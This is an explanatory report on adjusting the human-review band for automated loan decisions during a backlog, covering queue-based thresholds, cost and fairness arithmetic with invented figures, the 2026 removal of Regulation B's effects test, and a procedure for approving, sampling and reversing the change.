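Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the minute before. If that held here, reviewers would keep at least two-thirds of their current 10%, or 6.7%, and the shorter review would meet the 5.6% threshold. But some minutes in a loan review matter more than others. In a case like the near-retiree's, a reviewer who skips the phone call loses the whole benefit of the review.

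Clearing the backlog with shortened reviews would take nearly seven days and about 1,640 reviews. If the average avoidable loss is $500 and reviewers remove 7% of it instead of 10%, the lender loses $15 a case, or about $24,500 in total. That is more than the $21,600 cost of four temporary reviewers, and the shortened reviews affect every reviewed applicant, including those for whom review matters most.

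### The case for letting the threshold follow the queue

Narrowing the review band keeps the full 45 minutes for the cases that still reach a person. The argument for it is that the original band is right only for a quiet week, because it ignores the delay each review causes for others when there is a backlog. When 600 cases are waiting, reviewing one more makes the queue one case longer until the backlog clears. A case added on the first day of the 75-day recovery therefore causes 75 case-days of waiting for other people.

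Lykouris and Weng build the delay into the decision to review. Their rule sends a post of type k to a reviewer only if:

β × rₖ × ℓₖ ≥ Qₖ

The term rₖ is the harm expected in each period if software decides alone, and ℓₖ is the number of periods the harm would last. Their product is the loss that review could avoid. Qₖ is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β (beta) is a weight that puts the loss and the queue on the same scale. As the queue grows, only posts with more at stake go to a reviewer.

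An example from content moderation, in which reviewers can handle half of the incoming posts, shows why neither full automation nor full human review works. If software decides everything, its mistakes go uncorrected for the posts' whole lifetime. If every post goes to a reviewer, the queue grows until most posts expire before anyone reads them.

The rule needs adjusting for loans, because a harmful post does damage while it waits for review, but an undecided loan can't default. Delay hurts the lender when applicants withdraw or miss the purchase they needed the money for, so the lender would have to estimate its own weight for delay.

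Saketos and colleagues prove that the best threshold depends on the backlog in their model of a language model that can refer questions to experts. If b questions are waiting, the system should refer a question when the language model's accuracy at that level of confidence is below:

τ(b) = 1 − M(b) / c

M(b) is the total burden of referring one more question, including the expert's time and the delay to others, and c is the loss from a wrong answer. A longer queue raises M(b) and lowers the threshold τ (tau), so fewer questions qualify for referral.

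Queue length can change the referral threshold substantially. In one of the paper's test settings, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a referral and 0.03 per round for each waiting question, and experts finish a question in about one round in three. In the final round, the formula gives a threshold of 69% when the queue is empty and 9% when seven questions are waiting. If the system had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, it would refer the question when the queue was empty but answer it alone when seven were waiting.

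Alves and colleagues start from a fixed number of reviews instead of a price for delay. For each day's cases, their method chooses the assignments that maximise:

the sum of P(i, a) × A(i, a)

P(i, a) is the estimated chance that decision-maker a, either the software or a particular reviewer, gets case i right. A(i, a) is 1 if that decision-maker receives the case and 0 otherwise. Every case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and no reviewer exceeds the day's quota. The method gives more weight to more serious mistakes.

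Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of two applications. The software has a 60% chance of deciding the first correctly, and the reviewer has an 80% chance. For the second, the figures are 55% and 70%. The method sends the first to the reviewer, because review raises the chance of a correct decision by 20 percentage points, compared with 15 for the second. A band based on the software's confidence would send the second, because its confidence is lower for that application.

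In simulated fraud reviews, this method did better in five of six settings than a simpler one that filled the best analyst's quota first. The result in the sixth was inconclusive. The method requires a record of each reviewer's past accuracy, which many lenders won't have. Alves and colleagues also warn that it may give the best reviewers the hardest cases, making their results look worse than other reviewers'. They suggest giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases so that their results can be compared fairly.

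### The narrower band and its apparent cost

The lender can apply the idea by adding a congestion charge to the $45 cost of a review. Its reviewers remove a tenth of the avoidable loss, so a case should go to a person only if:

0.10 × avoidable loss ≥ $45 + congestion charge

With a charge of $4.50, the avoidable loss must be at least $495. This narrows the band from an 8.3–25% chance of default to 9.2–17.5%. Suppose 100 cases a day fall in the narrower band and software decides the other 52.

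The charge can rise and fall with the backlog, for example by 75 cents for every 100 waiting cases.

| Backlog (all figures invented) | Congestion charge | Review band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 8.3% to 25% |
| 300 | $2.25 | 8.8% to 21.3% |
| 600 | $4.50 | 9.2% to 17.5% |
| 900 | $6.75 | 9.6% to 13.8% |
| 1,200 | $9.00 | 10% only |

If the lender holds the charge at $4.50, it clears the backlog in ten working days and releases 520 cases to the software. If it recalculates the charge each morning and releases fewer cases as the charge falls, it takes about 22 days to clear the backlog and releases about 420 cases.

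Counting only its own costs, the lender appears to lose very little by loosening the threshold. Reviewing any of the released cases would have gained it at most $4.50 after paying for the review, so releasing 52 a day costs at most $234. Over ten days that is at most $2,340, about a ninth of the price of four temporary reviewers. Applicants just above 8.3% are approved immediately, everyone still in the queue gets a quicker answer, and reviewers keep enough time to make their phone calls.

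### What the $4.50 leaves out

The calculation includes a $45 saving for each skipped review, but the lender pays its 20 reviewers the same salaries whether they decide 152 new cases a day or 100. If the lender had waited, they would have reviewed all 520 released cases by day 75. By narrowing the band, it gives up between $45 and $49.50 of prevented losses on each case, or about $24,600 in total, and leaves reviewers idle once the backlog has cleared. This total is more than four temporary reviewers would cost. The $4.50 figure is right only if the lender has equally valuable work for the reviewers afterwards, such as postponed quality checks.

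The change also costs applicants money. Most of the released range lies above 17.5%, where software declines everyone. Suppose 44 of the 52 daily cases fall there. Reviewers approve 30% of applicants who score from 50 to 54, and at that rate they would have approved about 13 of the 44. If losing the loan costs each of them $300, the total is about $3,900 a day, roughly 17 times the lender's $234.

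The result also depends on how good the reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer always finds the right answer, as do Saketos and colleagues. The lender's 10% allows for mistakes but is only an estimate. If reviewers remove 12% of the avoidable loss, each released case costs the lender between $9 and $14.40, even if it does save the $45.

The lender may not discover the true figure, because released cases stop producing evidence. Lykouris and Weng describe a platform where text posts fill the review queue and reviewers never reach the videos. The software has no reviewed videos to learn from, so it leaves every video up, although 95% are harmful. They propose reserving one place in the queue for a post the software needs to learn about, which reviewers take first.

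Saketos and colleagues found a similar danger in tests on medical exam questions, where the language models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A rule that treated that confidence as accurate had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the researchers' best learning method. Below-threshold testing can protect the lender with little delay. If reviewers examine five of the 52 released cases each day, chosen at random, the backlog takes 11 days to clear instead of ten, and the lender gets about 55 results.

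A temporary change may also become permanent. U.S. Bank kept its limits on alerts for years. Once the backlog has gone, 100 cases a day would occupy only 13 reviewers, and a manager may cut the jobs of the seven left idle. If the lender then restored the original band, its backlog would grow by 48 cases a day. Tying the charge to the backlog widens the band as the queue shrinks, but this helps only if the lender keeps enough staff to review the added cases. Whoever approves the change should therefore set its end date and protect the staffing until then.

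Finally, the same applicant gets a different process in a busy week. A person would normally read the file of someone with a 20% chance of default, but when the queue is too long the software refuses them. This may affect some groups more than others, and checking for that needs a separate test.

Busy periods can also bring riskier cases. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer should check an AI system's draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds:

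θ / (κ × K)

θ is the cost of the reviewer's time and rises with congestion, κ measures how quickly review finds errors, and K is the cost of missing an error. In the paper's example, a riskier mix of drafts lengthened the queue and raised the threshold for review from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer skipped more drafts just as more of them contained errors. The lender could face the same problem if its surge came from a failed competitor's customers, whose default rates it doesn't know.

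The lender could reduce the harm by letting applicants in the released range choose between an immediate automated decision and a review within four working days. The near-retiree would have good reason to wait. If half of the 44 applicants facing automatic refusal chose a review, 122 cases a day would arrive and the backlog would clear in about 16 working days, nearly as fast as with four more reviewers.

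### An order of preference

For this backlog, the lender should first try to borrow trained reviewers for three weeks, if enough applicants are withdrawing to justify the cost. If few are withdrawing, or no trained reviewers are available, it should wait and handle the oldest cases first. AI preparation is the next option, but only if the lender has already tested the system on its own files.

Narrowing the band of cases sent for review is a reasonable fallback if applicants can still choose to wait for a person, reviewers sample the cases no longer sent to them, and the charge falls as the backlog shrinks. A general limit on applications is far too drastic for a four-day queue. Shortening every review should be the last resort, because the lender would have trouble detecting the harm it caused.

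Several conditions would change this order:

- **The wait approaches a legal deadline.** At about 3,400 cases, a new application would wait 21 working days, close to the 30-day US limit. Waiting is then no longer acceptable, and narrowing the band or limiting applications may be better than late decisions or hurried reviews.
- **The higher volume is permanent.** If 190 cases a day keep arriving, the lender needs at least 24 reviewers just to keep up. It should recruit, and use a narrower band only until the recruits are ready.
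- **Tests show that reviewers add too little.** If they remove less than 8.3% of the avoidable loss, the lender has a reason to loosen that doesn't depend on the backlog. It would still need to check that the software decides those cases well enough alone.
- **Shorter reviews prove as accurate.** The lender should then adopt them in quiet weeks too.
- **The law requires a person.** Narrowing the band is then ruled out for refusals such as a Washington health insurer's on medical grounds, and it is harder to justify for a lender in the EU.

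## Testing whether a threshold change harms some groups more

When the invented lender narrows its review band to clear a backlog, software decides 52 more applications a day and refuses most of them. The change harms some groups more than others if those groups are over-represented among the 52. People with short credit records are likely to be, because a score tells the lender less about them. (All the lender's figures in this section are invented.)

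### Who fills the review band

Suppose 100 people with long credit records and 100 with short ones apply for loans, and 15 in each group would default. Long records help the software distinguish risky applicants from safe ones. It gives 60 of them a 5% chance of default and the other 40 a 30% chance, so it approves the 60, declines the 40 and sends nobody to a reviewer. Short records contain less information, so the software's predictions stay closer to the average. It gives 50 people an 11% chance and 50 a 19% chance, which puts all 100 in the original review band of 8.3% to 25%.

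Both sets of predictions are right on average. But when the lender narrows the band to 9.2–17.5%, software now refuses half of the people with short records, while nothing changes for those with long ones.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how much less credit scores reveal about some groups of US mortgage applicants than about others. They used credit reports from a panel of 50 million people to check how well a common credit score predicted serious arrears over the next two years. For applicants who had been refused a mortgage, they looked at missed payments on other debts, such as car loans.

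The main measure, AUC, is the chance that a score ranks someone who repays above someone who defaults. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect scoring would give 1. The AUC was 7% lower for ethnic minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. It was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

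The gap in score precision hardly changed when Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, including machine learning models. Differences in what the credit files contained, such as few accounts or a past default, explained 46% to 53% of the gap. Some of the rest may reflect less stable incomes, which make default harder to predict from any file. They estimated that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half, though this figure comes from a model of the mortgage market. They also had to infer ethnicity from names and addresses.

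A reviewer can sometimes fill gaps in a short file, for example by asking for payslips. This fits the finding by Costello and colleagues that discretion helped with little-known firms. If the lender's reviewers remove 12% of the avoidable loss on short files instead of 10%, reviewing an applicant with a 19% chance of default gains about $13 after costs. This exceeds the $4.50 congestion charge, so the lender would keep this applicant in the band under its own cost rule.

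There is little direct evidence on which groups lenders send to reviewers. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, argue that applicants from under-represented groups go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. The paper bases this on a hypothetical credit model and earlier research, not on measurements of a lender's queue.

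*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) used survey data from four East African countries to test a system that combines a simple scorecard with a more complex model that is harder to explain. It measured how often each group's results depended heavily on the complex model. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get such a result. The gap was 32 points between people with at most primary education and those with more, and there was almost none between men and women. The system predicted who had a bank account, not who would default, and it sent nobody to a human reviewer. But a lender can apply the same test to its review band by calculating the share of each group that falls inside it.

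### When software is confident and wrong

Sending uncertain cases to people can make the software's remaining decisions less equal across groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models that could abstain when unsure, as the lender's software does inside the band. The tests used five image and text datasets, none of them about credit.

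In one task, the model judged whether one sentence followed from another. When it answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, instead of all of them, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst, but the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

Narrowing a review band reverses this process, because the software then decides cases that people used to review. In the sentence task, that would shrink the gap from 20 points to 12 but make the answers worse for both groups. A lender that compared groups only among automated decisions could therefore report that the change had made lending fairer. It needs to compare all applicants, including those whose cases were decided by people.

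In another task, identifying hair colour in photographs, abstaining made accuracy worse for the worst-served group. The model had learned to use the person's gender as a clue, and its confidence was often high even when that clue led to a wrong answer. A lender can have the same problem with cases outside its review band. The software may wrongly conclude, with a high confidence score, that the near-retiree with the severance payment has no income.

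Jones and colleagues largely avoided the problem by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before letting the models abstain. This method requires knowing each person's group during training. It may also help less in lending, where Blattner and Nelson traced much of the gap to the credit files.

Abstention can also make decisions fairer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Schreuder and Chzhen that software can't always meet certain fairness criteria if it has to decide every case. It also cites a 2024 method by Yin and colleagues that balances abstentions across groups. But according to the paper, abstaining on low confidence affects small subgroups disproportionately, and tests of broad groups can miss this. A lender that compares only men with women and older with younger applicants would miss a problem confined to older women.

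### The narrowed band, group by group

Suppose 800 of the lender's 1,000 daily applicants belong to group A and 200 to group B. With the original band, the lender approves 70% of A and 56% of B. The ratio of B's approval rate to A's is 0.80.

The narrower band takes 52 cases out of human review. The software now approves 12 of them and refuses 40. Reviewers had been approving 75% of the cases the software now approves and 40% of those it now refuses, at the same rates in both groups.

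| Per 1,000 applicants (all figures invented) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Approved with the original band | 560 | 112 |
| Released cases that software approves | 9 | 3 |
| Of these, reviewers would have approved | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| Released cases that software refuses | 23 | 17 |
| Of these, reviewers would have approved | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Approved with the narrower band | 553 | 106 |
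| New approval rate | 69.1% | 53.0% |

The ratio falls to 0.77. Each group loses six or seven approvals a day, but B is a quarter of A's size, so its approval rate falls by 3 percentage points and A's by less than 1. The software applies the same cut-offs to everyone. B loses more because it makes up 20% of applicants but more than 40% of those whom software now refuses. (The previous section split the 52 cases into 8 approvals and 44 refusals and assumed that reviewers approved 30% of the 44. Dividing those cases between the groups in the same proportions also gives a ratio of 0.77.)

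Other ways of clearing the backlog have less effect on B. The lender could release only the 12 cases that the software would approve. Or it could release those 12 and the 20 refusals with long credit records, and leave the 20 refusals with short records to reviewers. Suppose 12 of those last 20 applicants belong to B.

| Response (all figures invented) | A approved | B approved | Ratio | Working days to clear the backlog |
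|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original band and wait | 70.0% | 56.0% | 0.80 | 75 |
| Release all 52 cases | 69.1% | 53.0% | 0.77 | 10 |
| Release only the 12 approvals | 70.3% | 56.4% | 0.80 | 30 |
| Release 32 and keep short records in review | 69.5% | 55.4% | 0.80 | 15 |
| Keep the original band and add four reviewers | 70.0% | 56.0% | 0.80 | 15 |

Keeping short records in review takes five days longer than releasing all 52 cases, but it avoids most of the harm to group B. The lender can do this without knowing anyone's group.

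Letting refused applicants choose a human review helps B only if its members take up the offer. If half the applicants in each group whose refusals were released asked for a review, the ratio would be 0.78. If 60% of those in A and 30% of those in B asked, it would be 0.77, the same as without the offer.

The lender can estimate these effects before changing the threshold because reviewers have already decided last month's cases in the same range. It will have less evidence after the change. B's approval rate could differ by about 3 points between two ten-day periods by chance, so a real fall of 3 points might be mistaken for chance. Only about 21 of the roughly 55 results from below-threshold testing would come from B. If reviewers approved 40% of those 21, the true rate could be from about 20% to 60%.

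A US lender has a further difficulty with personal loans, because it generally may not ask applicants about their race or ethnicity. It can estimate them from surnames and addresses, as Blattner and Nelson did, but errors in these estimates make the groups look more alike. If a fifth of the people it labels B belong to A, it will measure a fall of 2.6 points for B instead of 3.

### The four-fifths benchmark

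The 0.80 ratio is well known because of US employment guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a hiring rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines apply to employment, and even there the figure is a rule of thumb. The lender's drop from 0.80 to 0.77 therefore does not itself break the law, and a ratio of 0.81 would not have guaranteed compliance.

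Researchers still borrow the 0.80 figure for lending. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) grouped applicants with similar finances into clusters and compared approval rates within them. Ten of 45 comparisons had ratios below 0.80, and all ten involved race. In one cluster, lenders refused 44.8% of Black applicants and 20.3% of white applicants, so the approval rate for Black applicants was 0.69 times the rate for white applicants. A gap that large deserves investigation, but the ratio alone can't show whether the applicants differed in ways the clustering didn't account for.

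The benchmark can also miss a large difference. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, even though the second group is four times as likely to be refused.

Lenders have no agreed limit on how much disparity is acceptable. In *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of people who work on fair lending, most participants blamed the variation between firms partly on regulators' failure to define one. Some wanted regulators to set a figure. Whether to act on a fair lending team's advice was a business decision. One participant asked why a lender will let its model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but won't accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

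The lender should report the number of people affected along with the ratio, and set its own limit before it sees the results. It should also investigate a fall in the ratio from 0.95 to 0.88, even though both figures are above four-fifths (0.80).

### Waiting times, document requests and fraud referrals

Approval rates don't measure how long applicants wait for review. Suppose 100 of A's 800 applicants and 52 of B's 200 fall in the original band. When the backlog reaches 600 cases, a reviewed application waits nearly four working days. Averaged over all applicants, that is about half a day for A and a full day for B, even if reviewers treat every file alike. Narrowing the band therefore reduces B's average wait more than A's, but B also loses more approvals, so a lender has to measure both effects to judge the change.

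For document requests, the lender should compare applicants with similar scores and incomes, and check how often the documents changed the decision. Requests can also distort approval rates if the lender leaves out applicants who give up after receiving one. If it leaves out ten such applicants from B, B's 106 approvals become 55.8% of 190 decided cases, and the rate seems almost unchanged from the original 56%.

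For fraud referrals, the lender should measure both the share of each group's applicants that the software refers and the share of those referrals that investigators confirm. Suppose the software refers 2% of group A and 6% of group B, and investigators confirm half of the referrals from A but only a sixth of those from B. Investigators then find fraud by 1% of applicants in each group, but 5% of B's applicants go through an investigation that finds nothing, compared with 1% of A's. This doesn't prove discrimination, because averages can hide differences in the kinds of cases referred, but the lender should find out what triggers the extra referrals.

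Comparing busy weeks with quiet ones helps separate the effect of a backlog from existing differences. The approval gap between A and B is 14 points with the original band and 16.2 with the narrower one, so narrowing the band adds 2.2 points. Busy weeks may also bring different applicants, so the lender should compare people in the same score range. It should repeat the comparison even if it doesn't change the band, because hurried reviewers may treat groups differently, as the busy mortgage lenders in Jo and Liu's study seem to have done.

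### The end of Regulation B's effects test

Until July 2026, US federal lending rules gave the lender a direct reason to run these tests. Regulation B included an "effects test", also called disparate-impact liability, under which a lender could be liable for unequal results without intending them. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* sets out the old wording. A neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change.)

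Under that test, the invented lender would have had a legitimate need to clear its backlog. It would have found it harder to explain why it released all 52 cases when it could have kept the cases with short records in review and finished five days later.

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing the effects test. The rule took effect on 21 July, and Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for such a test. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that this includes deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The lender would still break federal law if it narrowed its band to refuse more people from B, but if it did so only to clear the backlog, the unequal result alone would no longer violate the regulation.

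### The arguments over the change

The CFPB's main reason is the wording of the Act. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, the Bureau argues that the Act neither mentions disparate-impact claims nor contains the kind of language about effects that supports them under other laws. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on the Act's legislative history. The Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and KPMG (2026) reports that the Bureau concluded this phrase does not refer to an action's effects.

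The rule also follows a 2025 executive order for agencies to lower the priority of disparate-impact enforcement, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). Industry supporters said the change would reduce unnecessary regulatory burdens, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change.

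Opponents reply that "on the basis of" had a broader meaning when Congress passed the Act. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that employment law could prohibit hiring requirements with unequal effects, and reports in both houses show that legislators wanted the same approach for credit. NCLC adds that regulators applied the effects test for almost 50 years, and that Congress amended the Act several times in that period without removing the test.

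They also object to the likely results. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, argues that lenders can now use models that unnecessarily exclude creditworthy people and don't have to adopt a fairer alternative. The choice between releasing 52 cases and releasing 32 is a small example. The fairer option delays the lender by five days, and the effects test would have given it a legal reason to accept the delay.

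The Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They also object that the comment period was short and that the Bureau did not convene a small business review panel. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell analysis or software that lenders use to detect discrimination, so they also have a commercial interest.

The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The judge scheduled written arguments until 12 January 2027, so a ruling is unlikely before then. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit in federal district court in Boston on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The revised rule applies unless a court sets it aside.

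The opponents have a strong historical case, but the credit law's wording may matter more to the courts. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. In 2015, the Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act partly because that law refers to the consequences of an action. The credit law is less explicit. Since a 2024 ruling, federal courts have had to interpret such laws themselves instead of deferring to an agency, so neither the old regulation nor the new one settles the question.

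### What the Fair Housing Act and state law still require

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other loans secured on a home. It also covers loans for improving or repairing a home, which can include personal loans. If the applicant who asked for $12,000 wanted to replace his roof, the Act could apply.

In January 2026, the US housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation. Repeal would remove the department's detailed rules but would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision.

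For car loans, credit cards and other personal loans, the lender has to check each state's law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws against credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unequal effects may be unlawful there. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. A nationwide lender may find it simpler to run the same test for all its customers than to run it only in states where the law makes it relevant.

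In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that an uncertainty threshold could fail this test. They compare hiding an uncertain prediction from the reviewer with showing it alongside a warning. They think the warning is easier to defend legally because the reviewer keeps the information, but they are unsure whether it leads to better decisions.

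### Unequal scrutiny of insurance claims

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, restricts how insurers use outside consumer data, such as credit scores, and the algorithms that rely on it. Under the law, an insurer discriminates unfairly if this use correlates with race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic and produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, beyond what the insurance practice reasonably justifies. The law covers claims handling as well as pricing and underwriting, but it may not restrict a fraud score based only on the claim itself, because that score uses no outside data.

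Colorado's insurance regulator is applying the law one type of insurance at a time. It began with rules for life insurers in 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025. The rules require insurers to set up a system for governing their models and checking them for unfair discrimination.

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, a lawsuit filed in Illinois in December 2022, two Black homeowners allege that State Farm's claims software subjected Black customers to more scrutiny, with more paperwork and longer delays. They rely partly on a survey of about 800 of the company's policyholders in the Midwest. State Farm denies discriminating. In September 2023, a federal judge dismissed some claims but let one disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act proceed. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true, and a survey can't show what part the software played.

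The allegations matter for an insurer with a backlog because the way it handles a claim can harm the customer even if it eventually pays in full. If a homeowner waits three months for a new roof, the claim still counts as a success in the payment figures. The insurer needs to compare the time to payment, the number of contacts and the documents requested for similar claims to find such cases.

Reducing the number of investigations can also make scrutiny less equal. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups and investigates 20 from the first and 60 from the second. To shorten its queue, it raises the fraud score that triggers an investigation, and the numbers fall to 8 and 36. Both groups now face less scrutiny, but a claim from the second group is 4.5 times as likely to be investigated as one from the first, up from three times. If investigators find that most of the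 second group's 36 claims are honest, the insurer should check what is raising their scores before it relies on the new threshold.

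## Approving, monitoring and reversing a threshold change

The invented lender's estimate of the harm from a narrower review band may turn out to be wrong, so the lender also needs a way to notice within days and put the old band back. (All the lender's figures in this section are invented.)

### The steps in order

1. Write down the reason. If the software has improved, cite the test results. If the queue is too long, say so, or a later reader may assume that the lender had learned something new about the released cases.
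2. Remove the cases that the law reserves for people. A Washington health insurer takes out every denial on medical grounds, and a lender in the EU takes out refusals for which it has no legal exception.
3. Estimate the effect on losses and customers. The lender applies the software's decision to last month's applications in the range it wants to release, and counts those that reviewers decided differently, in total and for each group of applicants.
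4. Get approval from someone who doesn't answer for the backlog.
5. Set an expiry date, and a trigger that ends the change early.
6. Sample the released cases from the first day.

Approval is a weak check on a threshold change if the approver's bonus shrinks when the queue is long. US bank supervisors call the scrutiny a model needs "effective challenge". Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the people who provide it need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get it changed. A large lender's chief risk officer may meet all three conditions. At a small lender, the head of operations may be the only person who understands the review band, so a director might have to approve the change with outside advice.

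The approver also needs some authority to pay for overtime or extra reviewers. An approver without it will probably sign the change, because refusing would leave 600 people waiting.

The expiry date should work by default, with the software restoring the old band unless the approver signs again.

### How below-threshold testing works

The lender first tests applications just above and below the band sent to human review, because mistakes there are the best sign that a cut-off is in the wrong place. With the original band, it could test applicants with a 7% to 8.3% chance of default, whom the software approves, and those with a 25% to 28% chance, whom it refuses. After the band narrows, it should test the cases that no longer go to a reviewer. It should also test a few applications further from the band, because even the software's high-confidence predictions can be wrong.

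A computer draws the cases at random, sampling approvals and refusals separately to include enough of each. If managers chose the cases, or reviewers could swap a long file for a short one, the sample would be easier than the cases it is meant to represent.

The software withholds its decision on each drawn case and sends the file to the ordinary queue. The reviewer sees the application but not the score or the recommendation, and the applicant receives the reviewer's decision. A file without a recommendation would stand out, so the lender should hide the recommendation on some ordinary files too. If a delay would hurt the customer, as with a small claim that the software would pay at once, the software can issue its decision first and the reviewer can examine the case afterwards.

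A senior reviewer then sorts the disagreements. Some come from factual errors, such as a missed letter about a severance payment or a salary counted twice. Others come from different judgments of the same facts, in which case the software may have been right.

The pattern of errors determines what the lender should adjust. If factual errors occur all along the edge of the band, the lender should widen the band and test the next strip beyond it. If the errors cluster in one kind of file, sending that kind to a person is cheaper than widening the band for everyone. The lender has good evidence for narrowing the band if tests find almost no errors just outside it and reviewers rarely improve on the software's decisions just inside it.

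### What 300 cases without an error prove

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random cases is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true error rate is 0.99%, a random sample of 300 cases has a 5% chance of containing no errors. A lender that finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit, which is 5% for 60 cases and 2.5% for 120. A single error in 300 cases raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

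An error rate of 1% can matter. The lender's software normally decides 800 applications a day, so 1% would mean eight people a day. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 80 of every 100 planted errors, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

The arithmetic works for factual errors but not for differences of judgment. Reviewers have been approving 40% of the applicants the software would refuse under the narrower band, so the lender will never see 300 such cases in a row without a disagreement. For differences of judgment, it has to compare the actual rate of disagreement with the rate it expected.

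At 45 minutes each, 300 reviews take 225 hours and cost $13,500. A lender that reviews five cases a day needs 60 working days to finish, so it has to judge a short-lived change on a smaller sample.

### Why testing has to continue when staff are short

Five test cases a day use about 3% of the lender's reviewer capacity. With the change described below, they increase the time to clear the backlog from 20 working days to 24.

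Stopping the tests, as U.S. Bank did, would save those four days but remove most of the evidence of how the change is working while it is in force. The estimate in the third step is based on last month's applicants, who may differ from those who apply during a surge.

A lender that can't spare five reviews a day should do two. If reviewers found no errors in 48 cases over 24 days, that would put the error rate below about 6%. This is a weak result, but the sample is large enough to reveal a gross mistake. The lender could also ask qualified staff outside the review team to decide the test cases. As a last resort, it can draw the cases now and review them once the queue is shorter. Those results would come too late to stop the change, but they would show whether the lender should reopen any decisions.

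### The lender's change record

The lender below releases 32 cases a day and keeps doubtful refusals in review when the applicant has a short credit record. It offers a human review to everyone else the software is about to refuse.

| Item | Entry (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Reason | 600 undecided cases after a 20-day surge; no new evidence about the released cases |
| Alternatives considered | Waiting takes 75 working days, and 3% of waiting applicants withdraw each day; four temporary reviewers would cost $21,600, but none are available for six weeks |
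| Change | Review band narrows from 8.3–25% to 9.2–17.5% chance of default |
| Stays with reviewers | 20 refusals a day with short credit records; requests above $25,000; fraud flags; anyone who accepts the offer of a review |
| Legal check | US personal loans; no law found that requires a person to decide the released cases |
| Cases released | 12 approvals and 20 refusals a day; about 10 of the 20 should choose a review |
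| Expected time to clear the backlog | 24 working days |
| Expected cost to the lender | At most about $20,000 in losses that reviewers would have prevented |
| Expected effect on applicants | About 67 refused whom reviewers would have approved; approval ratio between groups B and A stays near 0.80 |
| Sampling | 2 approvals and 3 refusals a day, drawn at random |
| Early reversal | A case reserved for reviewers reaches the software; or 3 factual errors in the first 50 samples; or reviewers approve 18 of the first 30 sampled refusals |
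| Expiry | When the backlog clears, and no later than working day 30 |
| Staffing | All 20 reviewer posts remain until the old band returns |
| Requested by | Head of lending operations |
| Approved by | Chief risk officer, whose pay doesn't depend on the queue or on loan volume |

Of the 32 cases released each day, ten go to review because the applicant chooses it, which leaves 22 for the software. Reviewers also decide five of those 22 as samples, so nobody reads the other 17, or 408 over 24 days. Leaving a case unread forgoes between $45 and $49.50 of prevented losses. Of the 408 cases, 168 are refusals, and 40% of those is about 67 people. If losing the loan costs each of them $300, applicants lose about another $20,000.

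The combined cost is nearly twice that of four temporary reviewers, so the chief risk officer should ask how much effort has gone into finding them before signing.

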